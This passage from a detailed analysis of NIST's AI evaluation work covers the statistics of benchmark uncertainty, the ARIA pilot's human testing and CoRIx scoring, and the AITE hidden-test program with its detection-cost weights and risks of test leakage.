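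A second model might also score 80%, but by having an 80% chance on every question. The two compare as follows:

| | 80 questions always right, 20 never | Every question right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Its standard error, one run per question | 0 | 4 points |
| Its standard error, ten runs per question | 0 | 1.3 points |
| Standard error for generalized accuracy, one run | 4 points | 4 points |
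| Standard error for generalized accuracy, ten runs | 4 points | 1.3 points |
| Share of questions right in five runs out of five | 80% | 33% |

After a single run, the evaluator can't tell the two models apart, because each has produced about 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Repeating the questions tells them apart and makes the second model's score more precise, but only adding questions can make the estimate of the first model's generalized accuracy more precise. Reducing that estimate's standard error to one point would take 1,600 questions. Dividing the data as the International Network does increases the standard error. If only 25 of the 100 questions are left for the final score, the first model's standard error doubles to 8 points.

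The usual way to estimate the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the results by √n. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of AI 800-3, explains that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, as with the first model in the table.

The distinction matters when buyers compare products. Suppose a rival always answers the same 80 questions correctly, plus two more. It is certainly two points better on this benchmark, but it is much less certain to be better on questions of this kind in general, because the estimated lead has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Some pairs of the language models that NIST tested differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

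Neither standard error accounts for wrong answers in the key, contamination or the wording of the prompt, though CAISI acknowledges the last of these in its draft. "Similar questions" is also vague, because benchmark developers rarely draw their questions at random from any defined population. In the 1992 handwriting contest, a system with a 5% error rate would have had a standard error of only about 0.09 percentage points if the digits were independent, yet one of Grother's classifiers made four times as many errors on a different group's writing.

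### Ability and difficulty

Keller and colleagues propose a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model. This is a statistical technique that other fields have used for a long time but AI evaluators seldom use. In a simple version, the chance p that a language model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability, a, and the question's difficulty, d:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d.

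The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 92% chance on one of difficulty −1, and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.4. The method is "mixed" because it treats each model's ability as a fixed number but the difficulties as random draws, usually from a bell-shaped distribution. The evaluator can then average the chance of success over the distribution, including difficulties that did not come up in the benchmark. If the difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, this model's generalized accuracy is about 70%. That is less than its 80% chance on a question of average difficulty, because hard questions lower its chance of success more than easy ones raise it. CAISI has compared Chinese and American models on a capability scale based on a similar idea.

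The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in several languages. The method's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, but its confidence intervals were narrower.

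The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that the same questions are hard for every language model. A model that had memorized some of the hardest questions would break that assumption, and so would one that refused to answer questions about viruses. NIST says that the method, unlike simple averages, offers some ways to check its assumptions, and that these checks can reveal faults in a benchmark.

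The difficulty estimates are also useful on their own. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers had labelled the difficulty of their questions, for example as "hard" for an undergraduate or a graduate, or as suitable for an expert. These labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, and the typical difficulty was about the same for all three groups. Perhaps different questions are hard for people and for language models, or perhaps the writers misjudged their own questions. A question that even the best models fail may also have a wrong answer in the key, so difficulty estimates would give curators a list of questions to re-examine, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

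The method can also separate inconsistency on one question from variation between questions. This reveals a difference between two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, on each of which a group of the models averaged about 83%. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question, rather like the first model in the worked example. On the logic problems, they were less consistent, so one correct answer was weaker evidence that they would answer the same question correctly again.

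### Accuracy without reliability

The Princeton University researchers think this kind of unpredictability deserves much more attention than CAISI gives it. In over 500 benchmark runs, they tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers calculated twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changes such as a reworded request, ability to predict one's own failures, and severity of failures.

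Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The same agent often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on the next under identical conditions. Agents handled technical faults well, such as a server that did not respond, but could fail when someone phrased the same instruction differently. Most could not predict which tasks they would fail.

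If an agent always fails at the same 20% of tasks, a buyer can give those tasks to people, but if it fails at a different 20% each day, somebody has to check everything. The researchers therefore want CAISI to make repeated runs a basic part of every protocol, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes, since deleting a database and putting a date in the wrong format each count as one failure.

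Errors in the answer key distorted some of these measures even more than they distorted accuracy. On τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, some agents solved a task and said they were confident, but looked overconfident because the faulty key marked them wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, self-prediction scores improved for almost all the agents.

The researchers call their results preliminary and note that they used few benchmarks. The newest of the 14 models is about a year old, and its successors may be more consistent. But the argument for repeated runs doesn't depend on those particular models, as the worked example shows. NIST had supplied part of the answer before the comment arrived, because AI 800-3 gives evaluators a way to measure inconsistency separately, though it doesn't cover the severity of failures. Five runs also cost about five times as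 much as one, which matters to the small outside evaluators that NIST and its partners hope to encourage.

### Civil rights and sector benchmarks

Eighteen civil society groups raised a different objection in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance had tried out the draft on the question of whether language models steer homebuyers towards different neighbourhoods according to race. It concluded that the most important decisions come in the draft's first part, where the evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator could follow every later practice perfectly and still miss discrimination that the evaluation was not designed to look for.

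The groups ask CAISI to add two legal concepts to the objectives for systems in sensitive fields. The letter defines disparate treatment as a system giving different outputs for identical inputs depending on a person's race, sex or other protected trait. Disparate impact means that the system's outcomes fall unequally on protected groups. Evaluators would have to record whether their benchmark could detect either. The groups also ask NIST to support new public benchmarks for housing, lending, employment, healthcare, education, child welfare and criminal justice. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization that signed the letter, named these sector benchmarks as one of its two priorities.

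The alliance's trial also exposed practical weaknesses in automated scoring. Its staff found invented facts and faulty prompts only when they checked the raw data by hand. If the company that provides the language model used as a judge withdraws it, nobody can repeat the test.

An overall score can't reveal a gap between groups, and NIST's 2019 study of face recognition became influential because it reported each group separately. The request for separate results is therefore reasonable, and meeting it would take little extra work where the evaluator has the data. Other requests are harder to meet. The letter contains repeated requests that NIST "require" things, which it can't do through voluntary guidance. Paying for new benchmarks would mean supplying data rather than writing rules. Sector benchmarks would raise the question of how large a difference between groups is acceptable, which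 Grother and colleagues left to policy makers. A general document on method is probably the wrong place to settle that for both housing and medicine.

### Who gets a say

Both groups emailed their objections to CAISI, which accepted comments in any form, from a marked-up copy to a list of bullet points, for 60 days. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, though they might be subject to public disclosure. These two are known because the groups posted them online. Outsiders cannot easily see who else commented or how CAISI weighed the advice, and a revised draft would be its clearest reply to the critics.

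NIST also consults people through workshops. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in early November, announces the report of a meeting of more than 400 people on 14 May about harms from AI systems and attacks on them. Another report, AI 800-4, organizes findings from workshops with practitioners. NIST also has a consortium with six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation.

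The most elaborate route is the "zero draft", which NIST writes as a starting point for a formal standard. NIST began this pilot project in March 2025 because people repeatedly said that AI standards had to come faster and involve more kinds of expertise. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, lists four channels for contributions: email, listening sessions held by outside organizations, a working group of federal agencies, and the consortium.

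One of the two zero drafts in the pilot is on testing. Under the plan in NIST's *Outline* (2025), the agency would send the finished text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in the relevant part of ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations. If the committee proposed the text and the international body accepted it, the usual consensus process would begin, and NIST would have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor. This fits the American system, in which government agencies are "one set of stakeholders among many", according to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026).

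The planned standard is a framework of terms and procedures. It would distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. For example, a developer could verify that a chatbot answers within two seconds, but a hospital would still have to validate that nurses can use it safely. Testing would be one of several methods for doing either. In *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, Richards (2025) welcomed the project on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and praised the process as thoughtful and inclusive.

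The outline does not prescribe test methods, because the field is changing too fast. But in its March 2026 presentation, NIST put testing methods and metrics among the topics that are urgently needed and ready for standardization. It put test datasets in the next group, which needs more scientific work first. Perhaps NIST thinks that others can standardize individual methods while it supplies the framework. An evaluator who wants to know how many runs to do or how to guard against contamination will get more help from the AI 800-2 draft than from the planned international standard.

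The process has also been slow so far. The first complete zero draft, which covers documentation for models and datasets, came out in July 2026 (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation*, 2026), 16 months after the project began. On 30 July, NIST still listed the testing document as an outline, more than ten months after the deadline for comments on it.

A standing panel of experts would be the obvious alternative. The three arrangements differ roughly as follows:

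| | Public comment on AI 800-2 | Zero draft on testing | Standing expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is heard | Anyone who writes in | Anyone at first, later the members of standards committees | Whoever is appointed |
| Who decides | CAISI | INCITS/AI and the ISO/IEC committee | NIST, or the panel if it has that power |
| How fast | 60 days for comments, then no final text after eight months | Still an outline after 16 months | Possibly weeks for a narrow question, once the panel exists |

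A panel would suit recurring questions with technical answers, such as whether a benchmark is saturated or its answer key is sound. Its members could look at the evidence together, and NIST could pay them, as it pays TREC's assessors. Commenters are unpaid, which favours companies and associations that employ people to write to the government. But a panel includes only people its organizers think to invite. A group of statisticians and engineers might have raised Princeton's point about repeated runs, but they would have been less likely to test the draft on racial steering in housing. Who appoints the members also matters, because an administration that wanted more favourable findings on a company's models could change the panel more easily than it could silence the public.

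NIST could combine the two by having a small panel answer the public comments in writing, with reasons. That would give critics a reply and let readers judge it, though it would take some staff time.

### Drafts for other kinds of test

In August 2026 NIST published a draft that goes beyond benchmarks, numbered AI 200-2 and open for comment until 6 October. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method by which an organization designs an assessment to fit its own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and the assessment is made up of several "events", like an athletics contest. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the organization first sets out its objectives, then builds the assessment, carries it out and examines the results. This would suit the housing alliance, which could build an assessment around racial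 steering. However, benchmarks are meant for comparison, and organizations that each design their own assessment will find it hard to compare their results.

The newest draft deals with uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than they could without it, for example with an internet search. NIST opened the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February. An uplift study usually needs human participants, and their number limits the study's precision much as the number of questions limits a benchmark's precision. If 50 people try a task with a search engine and 30% succeed, while 50 others use both a search engine and a language model and 45% succeed, the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points. The standard error is nearly 10 points, so the model may have made no difference. Halving that error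 would take 400 participants instead of 100.

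## Human testers and annotators in the ARIA pilot

In spring 2024, well before it drafted its advice on uplift studies, NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a program in which recruited testers converse with submitted chatbots and trained annotators then judge the conversations. Five organizations entered seven applications in the pilot, ARIA 0.1 (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). An application is a working chatbot, including any filters its developer has added to the language model.

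Benchmarks usually assess only a chatbot's output. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) argue for using people because the output is only the first step towards harm. An evaluator also needs to know whether anyone will see the output, how they will understand it, and whether they will act on it.

Developers in the ARIA pilot give NIST access to their applications over the internet, whereas in its face recognition tests NIST receives a copy of the software. Schwartz and colleagues say that importing and freezing such large systems has become impractical. NIST connects through a small program provided by the developer. *ARIA*, a set of NIST workshop slides, lists the program's three commands, which open a session, get a response and close the session. Because NIST has no copy of the application, the developer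 can see the questions and could change the application mid-test. Testers see the same screen for every application, so they don't know whose product they are using.

### Spoilers, recipes and travel plans

The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious problem:

| Scenario | What the user wants | Harm it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Information about a series without its plot twists | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
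| Meal Planner | A meal that fits a diet or other preferences | Harms from personalization, such as bias |
| Pathfinder | Help with planning a trip | False information stated confidently |

Each scenario has guardrails, which are rules about what the application may tell the user. An application breaks them if it releases prohibited information or withholds permitted information, so a chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would fail the spoiler test.

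NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed script. The travel script had five prompts, including how to get from Gaithersburg to Baltimore by public transport and how the answer changes if one traveler uses a wheelchair. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its guardrails, for instance by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people first tried a chatbot on any subject they liked, then used the application for an ordinary purpose until they had what they needed, and then filled out a questionnaire.

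The stand-ins let testers repeat a test without handling real secrets, but they may predict the real harms poorly. Developers train models specifically to protect personal data and refuse dangerous requests, but have much less reason to train them to keep the ending of a television series secret. Similarly, if a meal planner forgets a nut allergy, that does not show it would treat people differently because of their race. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that NIST would have to establish in each round how well the scenarios approximate the underlying risks.

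### What the annotators decided

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues, according to the appendices of the pilot report, AI 700-2 (NIST, 2025). Of these, 964 were risk assessments, an average of nearly two per dialogue, made by four of the annotators. The rest covered the quality of the content, the course of the conversation, and the application's style and usefulness.

The annotators had reference material, such as facts about the television series, and were told not to guess at a user's intentions. NIST also withheld which kind of test a dialogue came from, though an attack is often easy to recognize. Their main question was whether the application had broken a guardrail. The report gives two sets of answers, one from before calibration, a process for settling differences between annotators, and one from after it:

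| Answer | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail broken | 185 | 49 |
| Guardrail not broken | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
| Question not reached | 223 | none listed |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Annotators were not asked the question if they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier one about whether the response reflected the user's request. Of the answers from those who were asked, 15% were undecided.

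Among the definite answers, the share of violations falls from 29% before calibration to 18% after it, but the two sets do not cover the same dialogues. The 267 calibrated answers can cover at most 267 of the 508 dialogues, so at least 241 have no calibrated verdict. If many of those contained violations, the share would have fallen even if no annotator had changed an answer, so the drop does not show that calibration made the annotators more lenient.

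Schwartz and colleagues had planned for annotators to discuss difficult cases regularly and try to resolve their differences in a formal review. If they still disagreed, NIST would keep their separate answers instead of taking a majority vote, since the disagreement might be informative. Senior annotators would then check a sample of the work. NIST would need to compare answers for the same dialogues before and after calibration to measure its effect.

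Disagreement among annotators matters more in ARIA than it did among TREC's relevance assessors, whose differences had little effect on how NIST ranked search systems. ARIA reports an application's risk on a fixed scale, so stricter annotators would give every application a higher score.

### From 9.00 to 6.30

NIST combines the annotators' judgments with the testers' questionnaires in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. It arranges the results in a tree, with individual answers at the bottom and an overall score at the top, so a reader can trace a high score to the questions that produced it. The pilot's trees measure only validity and reliability, roughly whether the application does its job dependably.

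In the meal planner's scripted test, the annotators' answers produced five scores. The application got 9.00 for not working as claimed, 7.00 for responses that did not reflect the request, 5.33 for broken guardrails, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for user dissatisfaction. Their average is

(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30.

There was no user questionnaire for the scripted test, so 6.30 is also the score for model testing as a whole. For red teaming and field testing, NIST averages the annotators' score with the testers' score. The results for the three published trees were:

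| | Travel planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The overall score is the highest of the three above it. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a NIST paper on the same trees, confirms that the top level takes the maximum and the lower levels take averages. Field testing also uses medians. For example, the field testers' five scores for the meal planner were 1.67, 2.03, 3.59, 1.67 and 3.33, and the tree uses the median, 2.03.

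Taking the maximum prevents good results in two kinds of test from hiding a bad result in the third. But Greenberg and colleagues warn that the meal planner's high scores in model testing came from small samples, and taking the maximum lets those scores determine the overall score. The average of the three tests would have been 4.16. The highest of three uncertain measurements also tends to be too high, for the same reason that the best of several Chatbot Arena ratings does.

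### How much the weights matter

Schwartz and colleagues call the pilot's equal weights "uninformed", and the weights have some strange effects. Red teamers try to break guardrails, yet the annotators' judgment of whether the meal planner's guardrails broke counts for one-sixteenth of the red-teaming result, because it is one of eight items in a score that makes up half of that result. The red teamers' rating of how relevant the information was counts for a quarter.

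If the annotators had given the meal planner a 10, the worst possible score, for broken guardrails under attack, and the red teamers' score for successful attacks had also been 10, the red-teaming score would have risen from 3.39 to about 5.78, with every other answer unchanged. The overall score would have stayed at 6.30, because the scripted test would still have had the highest result.

The choice between a median and a mean can matter just as much. The TV application's field testers produced scores of 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, which have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. If NIST had used the mean, the field-testing score would have fallen from 4.29 to about 3.46, and the overall score would have been the red-teaming score of 3.55. Neither choice is a mistake, but a buyer who saw only the overall score would not know how much it depended on that choice.

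NIST plans to explore different weights and ways to measure uncertainty. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for the program, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient". Future versions would let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. As with TEVV-Athlon, this would make results harder to compare.

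### What people found that the scripts missed

The TV application is the best evidence for ARIA's approach. It did fairly well on the scripted prompts, but field testers gave it middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which a benchmark of only those prompts would not have shown.

The field testers also typically answered that the application had revealed no spoilers, while the annotators gave it a score of 3.26 for broken guardrails in the same kind of test. Part of that difference may arise because the annotators also counted permitted information that the application withheld, which the testers' question did not cover. People who have not seen a series may also fail to recognize a spoiler, just as a traveler may not know that a recommended bus route does not exist, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that an answer was correct.

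The scripted test of the meal planner found much more risk than the field testers did. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults, that the application may have trouble with isolated automated prompts, or that the script may not resemble real use. The script gives some support to the last explanation, since seven of its eight prompts ask for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, including some "the more raw, the better", and the other is a complaint that the ingredients don't include cheese.

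Field testers said how likely they were to cook the meal, take the trip or watch the show, and explained why. Schwartz and colleagues wanted to learn whether people act on a chatbot's advice, and these answers come close to showing that. But the published trees leave the answers out, so they did not affect the scores.

The pilot was also too small to reveal much about rare harms. The CoRIx scores are based on 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Even if all 19 field testers had used the same application once without harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 15%. Many items use a seven-point scale, on which moving an answer by one point changes its CoRIx value by 1.67.

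### Why the scores cannot be compared

NIST warns readers not to compare the three applications' scores. Each published tree covers a different application and a different task, so a lower score could mean a better application or an easier task. The scores also have no margins of error. Greenberg and colleagues say they presented the results this way to keep people from ranking the models before the method could account for uncertainty.

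Schwartz and colleagues originally wanted shared scenarios that would allow "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and they said that CoRIx could compare one application with another. With seven applications and three scenarios, at least one scenario must have had three or more entrants, so different tasks were not the only obstacle to comparison. The more basic obstacle was the lack of error margins.

Trees are also harder to rank than single numbers. Greenberg and colleagues propose a mathematical rule under which one tree ranks as less risky than another only if it is no worse at any point. If the TV application and the meal planner had done the same task, the meal planner would have been better in red teaming and field testing but worse in model testing, so neither tree would rank above the other. The overall scores would still put the TV application ahead. Leaving the trees unranked reflects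 the mixed results accurately, but a buyer who has to choose one still needs to decide which faults matter most.

### The cost, and what came next

The pilot averaged about 73 dialogues and 226 annotations per application. If each annotation took 15 minutes, which is only a guess, annotating one application would take about 56 hours, not counting the testers' time, training, calibration and quality checks. Schwartz and colleagues describe the process as entirely manual and labor-intensive, though they hoped to automate parts of it later.

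An updated application would need new conversations and new judgments, whereas NIST can test a new face recognition algorithm on photographs it already has. The process is also slow, as it is for encryption modules. MeriTalk reported in 2024 that testing would take place that summer and fall, but the pilot report did not appear until November 2025.

NIST does not appear to have run a second round of ARIA. The program's resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists only materials from the pilot and its preparation. On 18 September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation, according to *Search Publications by*, a listing from its publications database. ARIA has thus moved, at least for now, from testing submitted applications towards explaining how to design such tests. NIST has also launched its AITE program,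 as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

The manual may help organizations that already have testers and a particular use in mind. Researchers who want to check the method would benefit more from the conversations and the annotators' individual answers. Schwartz and colleagues planned to release anonymized dialogues after each round, but the resource page does not list any. Greenberg and colleagues published their scoring code with example data in place of the real answers to protect participants.

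## Hidden test data in the AITE program

NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July, and NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the program. As in its face recognition tests, NIST scores submitted models on hidden data. Unlike ARIA, AITE needs no new human judgments for each entry. Outsiders can propose tests in any field, which makes AITE the closest NIST has come to a general service for auditing submitted models.

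### Two kinds of participant

A data provider supplies an original dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it. NIST runs models on the data and gives the provider the measurements. A hospital with unpublished scans, for instance, could learn which model reads them best without releasing the scans or setting up a test itself. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data.

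Anyone who accepts the evaluation plan and a participation agreement can take part, and a model must work with NIST's programming interface. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the agency posts every submitted system's results under the submitting organization's name, so a developer can't hide a bad score. NIST also promises a summary report at least once a year.

The program's road map has four phases (NIST, 2026). NIST will accept "a very limited number" of additional tests and models in the first phase, a small number in the second and a large number in the third. In the fourth, it will keep adding more as needs change. The road map gives no dates for these phases, which depend on NIST's capacity and on how many people want to take part. NIST eventually aims to offer a fully automated service with hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields. For now, it chooses data providers partly by how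 easy their tests are to add, and it tests models in the order they arrive.

NIST had already tried having participants supply each other's test material. In *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, Iyer, Seo and colleagues report on a challenge in which generator teams wrote summaries of documents on a given topic and detector teams had to tell AI summaries from human ones. Six teams made 48 valid generator submissions and 11 made 348 detector submissions, according to workshop slides from NIST (2025). As generators improve, they supply new and harder material for the detectors. The ground truth is also simple, since the organizer knows who or what wrote each summary. But the method only suits tasks that involve detecting AI output, and it would not produce new genomes with known answers. NIST scheduled further GenAI challenges, on text and on image watermarks, for October 2026.

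### The first three tests

AITE began with three tests and results from one open-source model, which NIST calls "Example Model 1". In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* still listed only that model, and NIST does not appear to have posted any others since. The bottom row of this table is a baseline for comparison, the score a model could get without looking at the images:

| | Quantum-dot control | Genome variant curation | Public-safety events |
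|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 641 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Metric (lower is better) | Mean squared error | Average error rate | Detection cost function |
| Example model's score | 0.27 | 0.561 | 0.069 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.24 to 0.30 | 0.549 to 0.572 | 0.031 to 0.104 |
| Score without looking | 0.22 or less | 0.50 | 1 |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons, and some researchers hope to build quantum computers from them. Adjusting the voltages that control a dot takes time and expert intuition. The model in this test sees part of a charge stability diagram, a picture of how the device responds as the voltages change. It must give the probabilities that the picture shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. The plan from NIST (2026) scores each image by the average squared difference between the model's three probabilities and the correct ones.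 If the correct answer is (0, 1, 0) and the model answers (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the error is

(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1²) / 3 ≈ 0.05.

A model that gave each state a probability of one-third every time would score no worse than 0.22, so the example model, at 0.27, did worse. It may still have picked the right state most of the time, but with too much confidence. If each image has one certain answer, a model that always puts 100% on a single state would score 0.27 by being right about 60% of the time.

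The genome test concerns variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. Software finds them by lining up many short stretches of sequenced DNA against the reference, but it makes mistakes. The model receives an image of a small region and a description of the variants that supposedly occur there, and must decide whether all of them are correct. The metric is the average of the rate at which the model accepts descriptions that contain a mistake and the rate at which it rejects correct ones. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.5, because one rate would be 0 and the other 1.

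The example model did worse than this too, by more than chance can easily explain. Reversing all its answers would have lowered its error rate from 0.561 to 0.439. Perhaps it systematically misread the images, or there is a problem with the prompt, the labels or the scoring.

### The detection cost function

In the public-safety test, a model looks at three frames from a video and answers yes or no to whether they show evidence of a public-safety event. It can miss a real event or raise a false alarm. The detection cost function combines the two error rates into one number, and NIST used a similar measure in earlier tests of software for spotting events in surveillance video. The formula is

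cost = C_miss × P_event × P_miss + C_false × (1 − P_event) × P_false.

P_miss is the share of events that the model misses, and P_false is the share of uneventful clips that it flags as events. P_event is the assumed share of clips that contain an event, and C_miss and C_false are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. In the test plan, NIST (2026) sets P_event at 1%, C_miss at 1 and C_false at 20. NIST then divides the result by the cost of the best policy that ignores the pictures. With these values, that policy is to always answer no, which has a cost of 0.01.

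Suppose a model misses 10% of events and raises a false alarm on 1% of uneventful clips. Its cost is

1 × 0.01 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.199,

and dividing by 0.01 gives 19.9. In 10,000 clips with 100 events, this model would find 90 of the events and raise 99 false alarms. The metric makes it about 20 times worse than a system that never raises an alarm at all.

That is a strange result for a test whose plan begins with the lives and property that a slow response can cost. A false alarm here means that a dispatcher looks at some pictures unnecessarily, and NIST's weights make one such look as bad as missing 20 events. There is a case for penalizing false alarms, since dispatchers who get too many may start to ignore them. But a ratio of 20 to 1 is hard to defend, and NIST may have transposed the numbers. Reversing them changes the verdict:

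| Model | Events missed | False alarm rate | Cost with NIST's weights | Cost with the weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10% | 1% | 19.9 | 0.15 |
| Cautious | 50% | 0.01% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Always answers no | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The weights also make the example model's score of 0.069 hard to interpret. With NIST's weights, the normalized cost simplifies to P_miss + 1,980 × P_false. A single false alarm in 3,000 clips would add at least 0.66, so a score of 0.069 would mean that the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events. But if NIST posted the cost before dividing it by 0.01, the normalized cost would be nearly 7, which could come from about ten false alarms. If NIST reversed the weights when scoring, a model with 2% misses and 1% false alarms would also score about 0.069. Publishing the two error rates next to the combined cost would show which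 interpretation is correct.

Even 3,000 clips are too few for weights like these. By the 3/n rule, a model that made no mistakes on them could still have an actual false alarm rate of 0.1% and a normalized cost of about 2, so the test can't show with 95% confidence that the model is better than always answering no. NIST calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results and rescoring them. If the results contain no false alarms, the new samples won't either, and the interval won't account for the most heavily weighted error.

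### Who checks the answers

All three plans describe how the labels were produced, but the amount of checking varies. For the quantum dots, an algorithm based on established physics assigned the labels, and four experts independently inspected every diagram. For the genome test, the labels come from an assembly that combines several sequencing technologies. NIST (2026) describes earlier work that validated this approach, but an expert only "spot sanity checked" the new data. For the public-safety test, human annotators labeled scripted videos, and the plan doesn't report how often they agreed.

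The annotators watched the video, while the model gets three still frames. If an event is visible in the video but not in those frames, the model could answer correctly about the frames and still lose a point.

Outside data providers will add to this difficulty. NIST invites them because they know their field better than it does, but that also means it may be unable to tell whether their labels are right. The road map's criteria for choosing providers are ease and impact, and it sets no minimum standard for the labels. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could examine the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified because the problems were public, but a developer who suspects a mistake in an AITE test cannot see the test data.

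NIST could pay independent experts to relabel a random sample of each new dataset. If they found no errors in 300 items, NIST could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the labels were wrong. Relabeling would be cheap for pictures of quantum dots and much more expensive for tasks that take a specialist an hour each.

Data providers might also have an interest in the result. The road map does not clearly bar a company from supplying a dataset and then entering a model, even though the company would already have the questions and answers. NIST should at least mark such entries on the leaderboard.

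### Closed models and secret questions

In its question-and-answer page *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive material that is not classified. However, the road map lists enough security for this kind of operational data as one of the aims for the finished program, so an early data provider would be wise to ask what is already in place.

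These protections work best when NIST has the model on its own computers. NIST already isolates entries in another program, which tests software that looks for hidden tampering in AI models. Under the rules in NIST's *Submission*, NIST runs each entry inside a virtual machine with no network connection, so the entry can't send the test data anywhere. AITE could treat open-weight models the same way.

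AITE is open to any model that "can adhere to the API" (programming interface), but this condition alone doesn't determine where a closed model runs. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer could save the test images. The developer wouldn't receive the answers, but one expert could label all 641 quantum-dot images in about 11 hours, at a minute per image.

A participation agreement can forbid this. For example, NIST's rules for GenAI challenges bar participants from examining the test data by hand or training on it, and require them to stop using it when the challenge ends. Such rules probably deter large companies, which have reputations and contracts to lose. But violations would be hard to detect, because a model that had trained on the questions would appear to have improved.

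CAISI is looking for a technical solution. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes a research agreement that CAISI signed before AITE's launch. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops software for computing on data that organizations can't share. One of its tools, PySyft, lets researchers analyze a dataset without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. In principle, a closed model could be run on a secret test on a machine that shows the model's developer and the test's owner only the scores. NIST has not announced that AITE will work this way.

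Until it does, the program's promise to keep providers' data secret conflicts with its promise to measure "top models" on that data, because many of the top models are closed.

### How long a test lasts

A hidden test stays useful for a long time if NIST runs the models itself and returns only a total score. Developers can still keep whichever version scores best, but experience with MNIST suggests this does limited damage when nobody trains on the test items. NIST's face recognition program limits developers to one submission every four months. AITE's road map has a queue but no such limit. AITE will probably need one, especially for a test as small as the quantum-dot test.

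Sending the questions to a developer's servers uses up a test much faster, since one run exposes all the images. NIST could limit this exposure by testing open-weight models first and sending closed models only half of the questions. With the genome test, that would leave 5,000 images that no outside company had received. If a later version of a closed model did much better on the half sent earlier than on the unused half, NIST would have reason to suspect that the developer had kept the questions. NIST could make this comparison only once per developer before it needed new data.

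### What a score predicts

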